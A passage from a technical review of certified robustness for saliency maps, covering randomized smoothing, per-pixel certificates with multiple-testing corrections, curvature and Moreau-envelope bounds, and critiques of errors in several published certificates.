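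The journal version (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence*) does not appear to have withdrawn the claim. A later abstract of *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* on IBM's research site still includes d = ∞. It also gives the improvement in measured robustness as about 12%, up from about 10% in the preprint. There seems to be no published correction.

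### Impossibility theorems from 2020

Three papers had already proved that smoothing cannot give ℓ∞ certificates of this size for labels. The preprint cites none of them.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that certifies a given ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier must have a standard deviation at least of the order of √n times the radius in 99% of the n pixels. For a radius of 0.03 and 50,176 pixels, this is about 6.7 times the range from black to white, up to a constant that depends on the gap between the two leading classes, and noise that large would hide the image.

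Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a wide class of independent noise distributions, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ this rate is 1/√n. They also found that no shape of generalized normal noise, the kind Liu and colleagues use, improves on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor when p is at least 2.

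At the same σ, noise with shape 10 is worse than Gaussian noise against small shifts of every pixel. The Gaussian divergence for one pixel is L²/(2σ²), which is 0.045 in the example, compared with 0.167 for shape 10. A noise density with steep sides makes a shift easier to detect, because more of the noisy values land where they would have been very unlikely without the shift.

Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit with a different argument. In high dimensions, a method that uses only the label frequencies under noise cannot achieve useful certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations much larger than 1/√n.

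These theorems concern labels, but they also apply to saliency maps. From any two-class classifier, we can build a base map that ranks feature 1 first when the classifier returns one class and feature 2 first when it returns the other. With K = 1, certifying this map also certifies the label. A smoothing method that certified large ℓ∞ radii for every base map would therefore certify them for every classifier, which the theorems rule out. A proof that also used information about the particular network could avoid this limit.

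### Which results remain valid

For ℓ2 perturbations with Gaussian noise, the certificate holds once the sum, the set S and the treatment of several replacements are correct. It also holds for ℓp norms with 1 ≤ p ≤ 2, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓp norm.

The ℓ1 certificate with Laplace noise also holds once its formula is corrected. As printed, the formula does not give zero for an unperturbed image. The coefficient α/(α − 1) should be α/(2α − 1), and L/σ should be multiplied by √2, not divided by it. Summing over pixels does not break the certificate, because the divergence is convex in the size of the shift. For a fixed total shift, the sum is therefore largest when the whole shift falls on one pixel. For the same reason, the one-pixel value for shape 10 is valid for perturbations with ℓ1 norm at most L.

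For ℓp norms with p > 2, the certificates need a factor that grows with the number of pixels, n. Liu and colleagues argue that their certificate is much tighter under ℓ∞ than the one from Levine and colleagues, because converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √n. But summing correctly over pixels introduces the same factor into their own certificate. In the example with four features and σ = 0.1, the pairwise radius of 0.25σ covers an ℓ∞ change of about 0.0001 on a 50,176-pixel image, or about 3% of one intensity level.

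With Gaussian noise, a user can also keep the gradual scores, divide the averages by v₁, and use the pairwise theorem and the counting argument instead of the Rényi bound.

Liu and colleagues also give a theorem on sampling error, but the printed inequality is an upper bound on the probability of success, and a guarantee needs a lower bound.

### Tests on photographs

Liu and colleagues tested the method on VOC2007, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the positions of objects. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and the base map was the plain gradient. They used 50 noisy copies and an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/256, or about 0.03, with 300 steps. Liu and colleagues report these overlaps for different noise levels:

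| Noise level σ | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap measured under attack | 0.535 | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.748 |
| Theoretical overlap | 0.169 | 0.480 | 0.652 | 0.707 | 0.729 |

They also varied the size of the attack:

| Attack size | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap measured under attack | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.628 |
| Theoretical overlap | 0.672 | 0.508 | 0.271 |

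The theoretical rows depend on the ℓ∞ certificate, so they guarantee nothing. They stay below the measured overlaps, but this does not support them, because one attack can refute a certificate but not confirm it. At an attack size of 0.02, the theoretical and measured values differ by only 0.002. A correct certificate that covers every base map and perturbation would very rarely come so close to the result of a single attack.

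The attack was also a weak test of the smoothed maps. Liu and colleagues searched for a perturbation that disturbs the top 2,500 pixels of the plain gradient map, then applied the same perturbation to Rényi-Robust-Smooth and Sparsified SmoothGrad. An attacker who targeted the averaged map directly, as Levine and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, would probably disturb it more.

Under this attack, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept about 10% more of its top pixels than Sparsified SmoothGrad when both used 50 copies. The advantage was largest with very few copies:

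| Noisy copies | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi-Robust-Smooth | 50.8% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.7% |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 22.1% | 41.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 57.0% |

Ties probably explain much of the difference at five copies. With five copies, each average in Sparsified SmoothGrad is a number of votes out of five, so tens of thousands of pixels share only six possible values. Liu and colleagues broke ties at random, following their reading of Levine and colleagues. Suppose that 1,000 pixels have five votes, 6,000 have four, and K is 2,500. The 1,000 pixels with five votes are always in the top K, and the other 1,500 places go to a random quarter of the 6,000. Two such random choices share 375 pixels on average, so the expected overlap is 1,375 out of 2,500, or 55%, even if the two maps are identical.

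The gradual scores of Rényi-Robust-Smooth rarely produce ties, because every rank has its own score. Their advantage at five copies may therefore be weak evidence of how the two methods respond to an attack. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of Sparsified SmoothGrad that breaks ties by the sum of the noisy gradient maps, but only in a separate test of how well the maps match the marked objects. They did not include that version in the robustness results. They also did not report the overlap between two maps of the same unaltered image made with different noise draws, which would show how much of the loss comes from ties and sampling.

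More copies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even 50 copies give only 51 possible values for about 50,000 pixels, so large groups still tie. The difference between the methods falls from 29 percentage points at five copies to 9 points at 30 copies. Part of the remaining difference may be a real benefit of the gradual scores, which preserve rank differences that a single cutoff discards.

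## Certifying each pixel separately

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately instead of certifying one number for the whole map. Their method marks each pixel as reliably inside the top share of the map's values, reliably outside it, or undecided. It needs only the finished maps, so it works with any explanation method, including those that use no gradients.

### Three outcomes for each pixel

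Anani and colleagues give the top fraction τ of pixels in each noisy copy's map a 1 and the others a 0, as in Sparsified SmoothGrad. (They write this fraction as K%. Their definition restricts it to 50% or more, but their experiments use 5% to 50%.) Unlike Sparsified SmoothGrad, their method treats the 1s and 0s as two classes, "in the top group" and "not in the top group", and each noisy copy votes for one class at every pixel.

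Let h̄_i be the share of "in" votes for pixel i over all possible noise, and let t be an agreement threshold of at least 0.5.

- If h̄_i is greater than t, the method certifies the pixel as in.
- If 1 − h̄_i is greater than t, it certifies the pixel as out.
- Otherwise it abstains, and the displayed map shows the pixel in grey.

The radius follows from the central lemma on Gaussian noise. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(h̄_i) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. "In" keeps its majority as long as h̄_i stays above 1/2, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. A pixel that starts above t therefore keeps its majority for every perturbation of length up to

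R = σΦ⁻¹(t).

With σ = 0.15 and t = 0.75, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The same argument gives the same radius for the "out" votes.

The theorem on ordered pairs has a factor of 2 because one perturbation can both lower feature i and raise feature j. Here only one share changes, and the method compares it with a fixed value of 1/2. The result matches Cohen and colleagues' radius for a two-class classifier.

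A radius of 0.10 is about three times the 0.03 that Levine and colleagues used on ImageNet, but it covers a change of one colour level in at most 650 of an image's 150,528 colour values.

The proof guarantees only that the majority stays the same. Suppose 80% of the votes for a pixel are "in". A perturbation of length 0.10 could lower that share to 57%, which is still a majority but is below the 75% threshold, so the method would abstain at the perturbed image. A pixel can therefore change from coloured to grey within the radius, though it cannot change from certified in to certified out. According to the theorem that Anani and colleagues use, the output at the perturbed image is identical, but the proof only establishes that the majority is. Ruling out the change to grey would require a share above 91% at the original image.

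### Testing 50,176 pixels at once

The problem of certifying many pixels together arose in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved the theorem above and designed its accompanying statistical test in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*.

They first considered two simpler approaches. One treats the entire segmentation as a single class, so a change at any pixel counts as a different class and hardly any two noisy copies agree. The other certifies each pixel up to its own largest radius and reports the smallest of these, so one unstable pixel can ruin the result for the whole image. With a fixed threshold and the option to abstain, the method can leave an unstable pixel uncertified without affecting the result for the others.

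The true share of votes is unknown, so the test uses a sample. Fischer and colleagues use a small set of noisy copies to guess the majority class of each pixel, then draw a separate set to test the guess. Using the same copies for both would bias the test in favour of the guess. For each pixel they compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least the observed number of agreeing votes if the true share were only t. A small p-value is evidence that the true share is above t. A wrong guess almost always leads to an abstention rather than a false certificate.

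Anani and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies and allow an error probability of 0.001. If that allowance applied to each pixel separately, 89 agreeing votes out of 100 would be enough to certify a pixel. But a 224 × 224 map has 50,176 pixels, so an image could contain up to 50 false certificates on average. Bonferroni's correction divides the allowance by the number of tests, which gives each pixel about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Each pixel then needs at least 96 agreeing votes, because at a true share of 0.75 the probability of 96 or more is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, while the probability of 95 or more is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

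Holm's correction is less strict but equally valid. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.001/50,176, the next with 0.001/50,175, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Fischer and colleagues used it for their main results, where it certified up to about 2% more of the pixels than Bonferroni's. Anani and colleagues do not name their correction but refer to Fischer and colleagues for the procedure, so they probably used Holm's too. With their settings the choice would seldom matter, because Holm's correction accepts a pixel with 95 votes only after about 83% of all pixels have passed with 96 or more.

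The gap between 75% and 96% comes entirely from the small sample. A pixel with a true share of 90% is well above the threshold, yet it has only a 2% chance of getting the required 96 votes. Bonferroni's correction would require about 82% agreement with 1,000 noisy copies and about 78% with 8,192.

The sample size also limits the radius. When Anani and colleagues raised t to 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for every explanation method. It would be zero for any maps, because at this threshold even a unanimous vote of 100 copies fails the test for a single pixel. If the true share is 0.95, all 100 copies agree with probability 0.6%, which is more than the allowed 0.1%. For the whole image, a unanimous vote would need at least 346 copies. Anani and colleagues also conclude that a threshold this high requires more samples.

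Fischer and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee that limits the probability of more than a chosen number of false certificates, for users who can tolerate a few errors. In their simulations with a million components, allowing a single error greatly increased the number certified. The gain is modest for a saliency map with 100 copies, where allowing up to 1% of the pixels to be wrong reduces the required agreement from 96 votes to 93.

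### Pixel certificates and overlap counts

The population map with eight features from the earlier example can also serve here. Its averages add up to 3, as they would if each noisy copy put three features in its top group. With σ = 0.2, t = 0.75 and no sampling error, the radius is 0.135 and the outcomes are:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "in" votes | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
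| Pixel certificate | in | in | abstain | abstain | out | out | out | out |

At the same radius, the top-K certificate guarantees an overlap of 2 of 3 features but doesn't show which two. The pixel certificates show that features 1 and 2 are reliable and features 5 to 8 are reliably unimportant, which a doctor could act on.

A feature certified as "in" is certain to stay among the five highest averages, but not necessarily among the three highest. As before, features 3 and 4 could both overtake feature 2. But the certificate guarantees feature 2 a majority of votes, and at most five features can have a majority when each copy contributes only three votes. In general, a pixel certified as "in" for the top 10% of each noisy map stays within the top 20% of the averaged map.

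The top-K overlap certificate can also give a guarantee where the pixel method abstains. Suppose each noisy copy puts two of eight features in its top group, three features receive 60% of the "in" votes each, and the other five receive 4% each. With t = 0.75, the pixel method certifies the five weak features as out but abstains on the three strong ones. With K = 3, the top-K certificate guarantees full overlap up to a radius of 0.20, which means the three strong features remain the top three. It can do this because it compares the features' shares with one another, and 60% is far above 4%, whereas the pixel method compares each share with 50%. Lowering t to just under 0.60 would let the pixel method certify all three as in, but only up to a radius of 0.05.

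### Certification rates for twelve methods

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs. Four of the networks are convolutional (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11), and the fifth, ViT-B/16, is a transformer that processes the image as 196 patches. LRP and CAM were not available for the transformer. The photographs were drawn at random from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than they would be for ordinary photographs.

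For each method, they measured the share of pixels certified as in or out. The last column shows the ResNet-18 results when the method scores the input pixels themselves.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Share certified at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score | Near zero |
| Guided Backpropagation | Keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network | Near zero |
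| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a reference image | Near zero |
| Input×Gradient | Multiplies each input value by its gradient | Near zero |
| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) | Passes the class score back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed | Second highest |
| Occlusion | Slides a blank square over the image and records the change in score | Low |
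| RISE | Weights thousands of random masks by the score each one leaves | Highest |
| CAM | Adds up the network's last feature maps, using the class's own weights | Low |
| Grad-CAM | Does the same with weights taken from gradients | Low |
| Grad-CAM++ | Refines those weights to show finer detail | Low |
| Ablation-CAM | Weights each feature map by the effect of removing it | Low |
| Layer-CAM | Uses feature maps from several depths of the network | Low |

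LRP and RISE also had the highest rates at the input on the other networks, except for LRP on the transformer. Anani and colleagues repeated the test at radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which at t = 0.75 require noise levels of about 0.25 and 0.33. The rates fell for most methods because more noise makes the maps less consistent, but RISE still had the highest rate.

RISE has an advantage even before certification because its masks come from a coarse 6 × 6 grid, which gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, and each map already averages 6,000 masked versions of the image. However, it needs far more computation. With 100 noisy copies, one certified RISE map takes 600,000 forward passes, or about 11 minutes per image at the earlier figure of 110 seconds per 100,000 passes.

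Anani and colleagues also calculated each explanation at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. All methods had higher rates there. For ResNet-18, this map has 7 × 7 positions, so the 50,176 pixels of the enlarged map depend on only 49 scores. Some of the extra stability therefore comes from lower resolution. On the transformer, gradient methods had low rates at both layers, and the CAM family also did poorly at the last layer.

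The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest rates at the last layer of the convolutional networks, but their maps there were nearly constant. Anani and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. A simpler explanation for ResNet-18 is that the network averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing the class scores, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every position, whatever the photograph shows. Such a map is perfectly stable because it contains no information about the image. Their examples for ResNet-18 show every pixel certified as outside the top 50%, which would be impossible if each noisy map had half its pixels in the top group. The method probably resolved the many ties by leaving tied pixels out of that group.

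A small τ can inflate the rates in a similar way. Suppose an explanation method ranked the pixels at random in every noisy copy. With τ = 0.05, each pixel would be outside the top group in 95% of the copies, so the certification procedure would certify every pixel as out if it knew the shares exactly. With 100 copies and a requirement of 96 votes, it would certify about 44% of them. With τ = 0.5, it would certify none. Anani and colleagues found that lowering τ reduced the share of pixels certified as in and raised the share certified as out, partly because a smaller τ puts fewer pixels in the top group. A comparison at τ = 0.5 is therefore the most informative.

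### What the results mean for gradient maps

Differences in radius, noise and number of copies may explain why the near-zero rates for gradient maps seem to conflict with the larger certificates that Levine and colleagues obtained for Sparsified SmoothGrad. Levine and colleagues used a radius of 0.15σ and 8,192 noisy copies, whereas Anani and colleagues used 0.67σ and 100 copies.

The simple model from the section on Sparsified SmoothGrad gives an idea of how much these differences matter. In that model, r is the correlation between the scores in two noisy copies. For τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.15, the expected shares of certified pixels are:

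| Correlation r | Radius 0.10, exact shares | Radius 0.10, 100 copies | Radius 0.10, 8,192 copies | Radius 0.03, 8,192 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 45% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 4% | under 0.01% | 2% | 40% |

The last column uses t = 0.58, the threshold that gives a radius of 0.03. If the noisy maps agree only weakly, a method could have a rate of almost zero in Anani and colleagues' test and still have 40% of its pixels certified at the smaller radius. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has reported this correlation for these networks.

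Using more noisy copies would also be practical for gradient maps. Computing 8,192 gradient maps takes roughly as long as 25,000 forward passes, about 4% of what RISE needs with 100 copies. Giving every method the same number of copies, rather than the same amount of compute, therefore puts gradient maps at a disadvantage.

The small sample probably isn't the whole explanation, though. LRP passed the same test with the same number of copies, and it also needs only one forward and one backward pass per map. Segmentation networks pass a stricter version. Fischer and colleagues tested their method on photographs of street scenes with about two million pixels each, for which Bonferroni's correction would require 98 of 100 votes. At a radius of 0.17, it abstained on only 7% of the pixels in one setting. They had trained that network on noisy images, which probably helped.

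Anani and colleagues attribute the low rates to the methods' reliance on input magnitude, which makes them more sensitive to perturbations. This could apply to Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which multiply by input values, but not to the plain gradient, which doesn't. A more likely cause is that derivatives change sharply between images that look identical, as Smilkov and colleagues observed. The version of LRP tested here may avoid some of these changes because, in most convolutional layers, it passes the score back only through positive contributions, so large positive and negative terms can't nearly cancel.

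A user who wants to rely on individual pixels would find a gradient map at these settings almost entirely grey. A smaller radius and more copies might recover part of the map. Otherwise the user would have to change the explanation method, accept a coarser map or train the network to have steadier gradients.

### Coarser classes and certified circuits

Abstaining discards information when the votes are split between similar classes. In segmentation, a pixel's label may switch between "car" and "truck" from one noisy copy to the next, even though nearly every copy labels it as some kind of vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies such a pixel as "vehicle" instead. The method uses a separate set of noisy copies to decide which pixels need a coarser class, because choosing the class from the test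 votes would invalidate the test. Certifying coarser classes reduced abstentions on four segmentation datasets.

In a saliency map, larger top groups can serve as coarser classes. A pixel that fails the test for the top 5% may still pass for the top 25%. Anani and colleagues show this by overlaying the certified maps for the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%, with darker colours for smaller groups. If each map has an error probability of 0.1%, the chance that any of the four contains a false certificate is at most 0.4%.

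The follow-up *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same voting to parts of the network instead of parts of the image. A circuit is a small subnetwork that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. They find it by running the network on a set of examples, and changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. The method randomly deletes examples many times, searches for the circuit using each reduced set, and certifies each neuron or connection as in the circuit, outside it or undecided.

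The noise here is the deletion, so the radius is a number of examples. Suppose each example is deleted with probability d, and someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability d^r, the random deletion removes every example affected by the change, and the search then sees the same set as before. The share of votes for a component can therefore change by at most 1 − d^r. A share above t stays above 1/2 as long as d^r is at least 1.5 − t, which gives

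r = log(1.5 − t) / log d, rounded down.

With t = 0.95 and d = 0.9, the guarantee covers five changed examples, but each search uses only about a tenth of the set.

Leaving out the undecided components often improved the circuits. On images that differed from the original examples, accuracy was up to 56% higher with up to 41% fewer neurons. In the language model GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at the same or higher accuracy. The guarantee covers a different threat from the pixel certificates. Replacing one image counts as a single change however much the new image differs, but slightly perturbing every image in the set would exceed the limit on changes.

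## Bounds on distance and bounds computed from the network

Sparsified SmoothGrad and the pixel certificates discard the sign and size of each gradient. The original SmoothGrad map keeps both, and a certificate for it can bound how far the whole map moves instead of counting features.

### The curvature bound for signed SmoothGrad

Let f(x) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to a chosen class, and let F(x) be the exact average of f(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the population SmoothGrad map is ∇F. The second derivatives of F (its curvature) determine how fast this map changes.

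The curvature of F in a unit direction v is

(1/σ²) · E[f(x + ε)(z² − 1)], with z = v·ε/σ,

where z is a standard normal draw. This formula needs no derivatives of f, because it moves them onto the density of the noise. The factor z² − 1 is positive when |z| is above 1 and negative otherwise. The average is therefore largest if f is 1 wherever |z| exceeds 1 and 0 everywhere else.

Write φ for the standard normal density. The derivative of −zφ(z) is (z² − 1)φ(z), so each of the two tails contributes φ(1), and the largest average is 2φ(1), or about 0.484. Swapping the 1s and 0s gives −0.484. The curvature therefore stays within 0.484/σ² of zero in every direction, and for any perturbation δ of length at most ρ,

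‖∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x)‖₂ ≤ 2φ(1)ρ/σ² ≈ 0.484ρ/σ².

With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, the map moves by at most 0.36.

A bound on this distance also gives a bound on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two maps. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) shows that if a map of length ℓ moves by at most a, and a is smaller than ℓ, the cosine similarity between the original map and the moved one is at least √(1 − a²/ℓ²). In the example, this lower bound is 0.93 for a map of length 1.

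A short map gets a weaker guarantee because the same movement turns it through a larger angle. Below a length of 0.36, the bound allows the map to reverse completely. This can happen with a function that is 0 inside a slab of width 2σ centred on x and 1 outside it. Its map at x is zero, but a move of 0.03 across the slab produces a map of length 0.360, and the opposite move produces the opposite map.

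By the slope argument of Salman and colleagues, the length of the map ∇F is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where p is the average probability of the class. Confident predictions therefore have short maps. At σ = 0.2, the limit is 2.0 for p = 0.5 and 0.13 for p = 0.99, and a map can have length 1 only if p is between about 0.12 and 0.88.

Using p in the curvature bound recovers part of the loss, because a function whose average is close to 1 can curve only slightly. For p = 0.99, which a perturbation could lower to 0.985, the map moves by at most 0.075. If the map has nearly the greatest possible length, the cosine similarity is at least 0.83. Most real maps are probably shorter, since only a half-space reaches that length.

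A high cosine similarity does not guarantee that the top features stay the same. Suppose a fifth of the features score 3 and the rest score 2. If the top fifth swaps scores with another fifth, the two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but no top features in common. The distance bound does guarantee the order of two features whose magnitudes differ by more than √2 times the permitted movement, or 0.51 in the example. A map with a Euclidean norm of at most 2.0 can have at most 15 entries that large.

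### The cost of estimating the whole vector

The bound concerns the population map, and a user has only the average of q noisy gradients. If no gradient is longer than G, the sampled map lies within

G · (1 + √(2 ln(1/(1 − p)))) / √q

of the population map with probability at least p, where p is now the confidence level. The number of features does not appear. With 8,192 copies and 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.038G. For G = 5 that adds 0.19 to the movement of 0.36, and the guarantee for a sampled map of length 1 falls from 0.93 to 0.83.

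The bound G on the gradient of f is hard to find. The range of f does not limit its gradient, because a probability can rise from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance, so the bound has to be proved from the network's weights.

The alternative is to estimate the map from the probabilities alone, by averaging (f(x + ε) − ½) · ε/σ² over the noisy copies. This takes only forward passes and needs no G, but the error can now grow with the number of features. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.2 and 8,192 copies, the typical error could be as large as 10.7, more than five times the length of the longest possible map. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 would take about 94 million copies.

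A known G also gives a second bound on movement, 0.80Gρ/σ, where 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal draw. At σ = 0.2, this bound is tighter than the curvature bound when G is below about 3. It holds for the average of any map whose length never exceeds G, including maps that are not gradients of a score.

### Uniformly smoothed attributions

In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) replace Gaussian noise with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. They certify a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps at x and x̃. Their experiments use integrated gradients, but the method accepts any map whose length is bounded by a known constant M.

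The proof compares two balls, centred on x and x̃. Both averages include the same maps where the balls overlap, so only the parts outside the overlap can make the averages differ. Let V be the combined volume of those parts divided by the volume of one ball. V is 0 if the balls coincide and 2 if they are disjoint, and the averaged map moves by at most a = M · V.

The next step is wrong because Wang and Kong assume that the worst movement is at right angles to the original map, which gives a cosine similarity of ℓ/√(ℓ² + a²) for a map of length ℓ. A movement that also shortens the map can turn it further. For the map (1, 0) and a = 0.8, their formula gives a guaranteed similarity of 0.78, but the map (0.36, 0.48) is exactly 0.8 away and has a similarity of only 0.6. The conversion in their 2023 paper gives the right answer for this example.

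When the published formula returns a similarity bound below 0.707, it allows the explanation map to move by more than its own length, so nothing is certified. All the reported similarity bounds for fixed attack sizes are below this threshold. They range from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST for perturbations of 0.5 and 1.0, and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet for perturbations between 0.5 and 2.0.

The bounds are so low because the images have so many pixels. Along any one direction, a uniform draw from a ball of radius r in n dimensions is nearly normal with a standard deviation of r/√n. A radius of 3.5, the largest in these tests, therefore corresponds to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.125 on MNIST but only 0.009 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph. At this radius, if a perturbation moves the input by 0.5, the balls around the original and perturbed inputs hardly overlap on ImageNet, and about 95% of each ball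 lies outside the other on MNIST. The corrected formula applies only when V is below 1, which limits the perturbation to about 0.17 on MNIST and 0.012 on ImageNet at the same radius.

Some of the MNIST values are also above the formula's maximum. At r = 3.5 and a perturbation of 0.5, V is 1.91. An averaged map can't be longer than M, so the published formula gives at most 0.46, but the table lists 0.51, 0.59 and 0.64 for three networks. A value of M that is too small would explain this. An integrated gradients map can be very long even when its entries have a small sum. For example, entries of 100 and −99.5 add up to 0.5. Wang and Kong call integrated gradients well bounded because the entries add up to the class score, but that sum doesn't limit the map's length.

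An attack on 200,000 images for each setting produced no map below its bound. The attack is designed to displace the top features rather than turn the map as far as possible, so it could easily miss the error.

The attack results do not depend on the proof. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.5, smoothing raised the share of the top 1,000 features that survived the attack from 34% to 39% for plain gradients and from 47% to 53% for integrated gradients. For networks already trained to resist such attacks, smoothing made little difference or lowered the share slightly.

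Wang and Kong also tried center smoothing, a general method for networks with structured outputs such as images. On MNIST, its upper bound on one minus the cosine similarity was already 1.2 at a radius of 0.1, so it was vacuous too.

### MoreauGrad

Optimization can also smooth a map, without random noise. Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, replace the class score f with its Moreau envelope,

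f_κ(x) = the minimum over y of f(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2κ),

and use the gradient of f_κ as the saliency map. The minimum looks for a nearby input with a lower score and charges for the distance. If y* is the best such input, the map equals (x − y*)/κ. It is also the ordinary gradient at y*, if f has one there. Gradient descent can find y*.

The guarantee depends on how sharply f bends downwards. Suppose that adding λ‖x‖²/2 makes f convex, so that its curvature is never below −λ. For κ < 1/λ, a perturbation of length ρ then moves the map by at most

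ρ / min(κ, 1/λ − κ).

The three-input score from the first section is the larger of two linear functions, so it is convex and λ is 0. With κ = 0.1, its map at x = (1, 0.66, 0.5) is (2.57, 1.65, −2). Raising x₂ by 0.02 changes the map to (2.48, 1.78, −2). The map moves by 0.17, which is within the limit of 0.2, whereas one entry of the plain gradient had jumped by 3.

The minimum of two linear functions has a concave crease, and no finite λ makes it convex. ReLU networks usually have both convex and concave creases, so Zhang and Farnia first average f over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the slope of f never exceeds L, the averaged score satisfies the condition with λ = L/σ.

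But the averaged score already has a stable gradient, which is SmoothGrad. The averaged score's curvature lies between −λ and λ, so the SmoothGrad map moves by at most λρ. The lowest MoreauGrad bound is 2λρ, at κ = 1/(2λ). A sharper analysis can't reverse the order, because the envelope turns a curvature of −λ into −λ/(1 − κλ), which is steeper. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer MoreauGrad to SmoothGrad for ordinary ReLU networks.

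The setting κ = 1 in the experiments is also hard to certify because it requires λ < 1 on images that Zhang and Farnia scaled to a typical length of 1. For a score between 0 and 1, the curvature bound guarantees λ < 1 only if σ is at least 0.70 for every colour value, and noise of that size would obscure the image.

MoreauGrad adds sparsity, meaning a map with many exact zeros. The sparse version adds a penalty η‖y − x‖₁, a constant times the sum of the absolute changes, to the minimization. This soft-thresholds the new envelope's gradient, so entries with absolute value at most η become 0 and all others move towards 0 by η. With η = 1, for instance, the gradient (3, 1.2, −0.4) becomes (2, 0.2, 0).

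Soft thresholding never increases the distance between two maps, so the limit on how far the map can move still holds. Setting small entries to 0 and leaving the others unchanged would break this limit, because an entry just above the cutoff could drop straight to 0. However, soft thresholding also reduces the map's norm, which weakens any guarantee about its direction.

Sparsified SmoothGrad applies a hard cutoff to each noisy copy before averaging, and the averaging restores stability. The final map may not be sparse, since a feature that enters the top group in even one copy keeps a score above 0. Because Sparsified SmoothGrad uses only ranks, doubling the class score does not affect it. The same doubling would usually make Sparse MoreauGrad keep more entries if η is unchanged.

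Zhang and Farnia measured robustness against the ℓ2 attack of Levine and colleagues, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and EfficientNet-b0 on the full ImageNet. MoreauGrad did better than SmoothGrad and Sparsified SmoothGrad on normalized distance, top-K overlap and visual similarity. These results cover only one attack, and they may reflect properties of real networks that the worst-case bound does not include.

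### Estimates from second derivatives

Bounds based on smoothing allow for functions as bad as the slab. A calculation on the actual network can rule out such functions, and it can also apply to the unsmoothed map.

Wang and Kong (2023) start from H, the matrix of the map's derivatives at x. For a plain gradient map, H holds the second derivatives of the score. Let ξ be the largest singular value of H, which is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. If the map were exactly linear near x, a perturbation of length ρ would move it by at most ξρ. The worst perturbation points in the direction that H stretches most, or in the opposite direction. Wang and Kong argue that at least one of these two perturbations keeps the label, so requiring an unchanged label does not lower the bound.

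Finding the worst perturbation exactly under an ℓ∞ limit is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Wang and Kong instead use a looser bound, ρ times the square root of the sum of the absolute entries of HHᵀ.

The bound assumes linearity, which fails often enough to make the bound an estimate rather than a certificate. In tests on MNIST with ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.05, between 1.3% and 6.2% of the attacked maps moved further than the bound, depending on how the network had been trained. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 0.1, at most 0.42% did. Multiplying the bound by a correction factor measured at one perturbed point per image made it hold for every attacked map, but other points could need a larger factor.

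For small movements, the estimates were fairly close to what attacks achieved. For one robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 estimate allowed a turn of 3.8 degrees, and attacks produced 1.8 degrees on average. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the estimate was 35 degrees and the attack average was 23.

The formula would give zero movement for a ReLU network's plain gradient, because it does not account for jumps in the gradient where the network's linear pieces meet. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, Wang and Kong replaced the ReLUs with softplus, so their numbers are for the softplus network.

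### Regions where the gradient is constant

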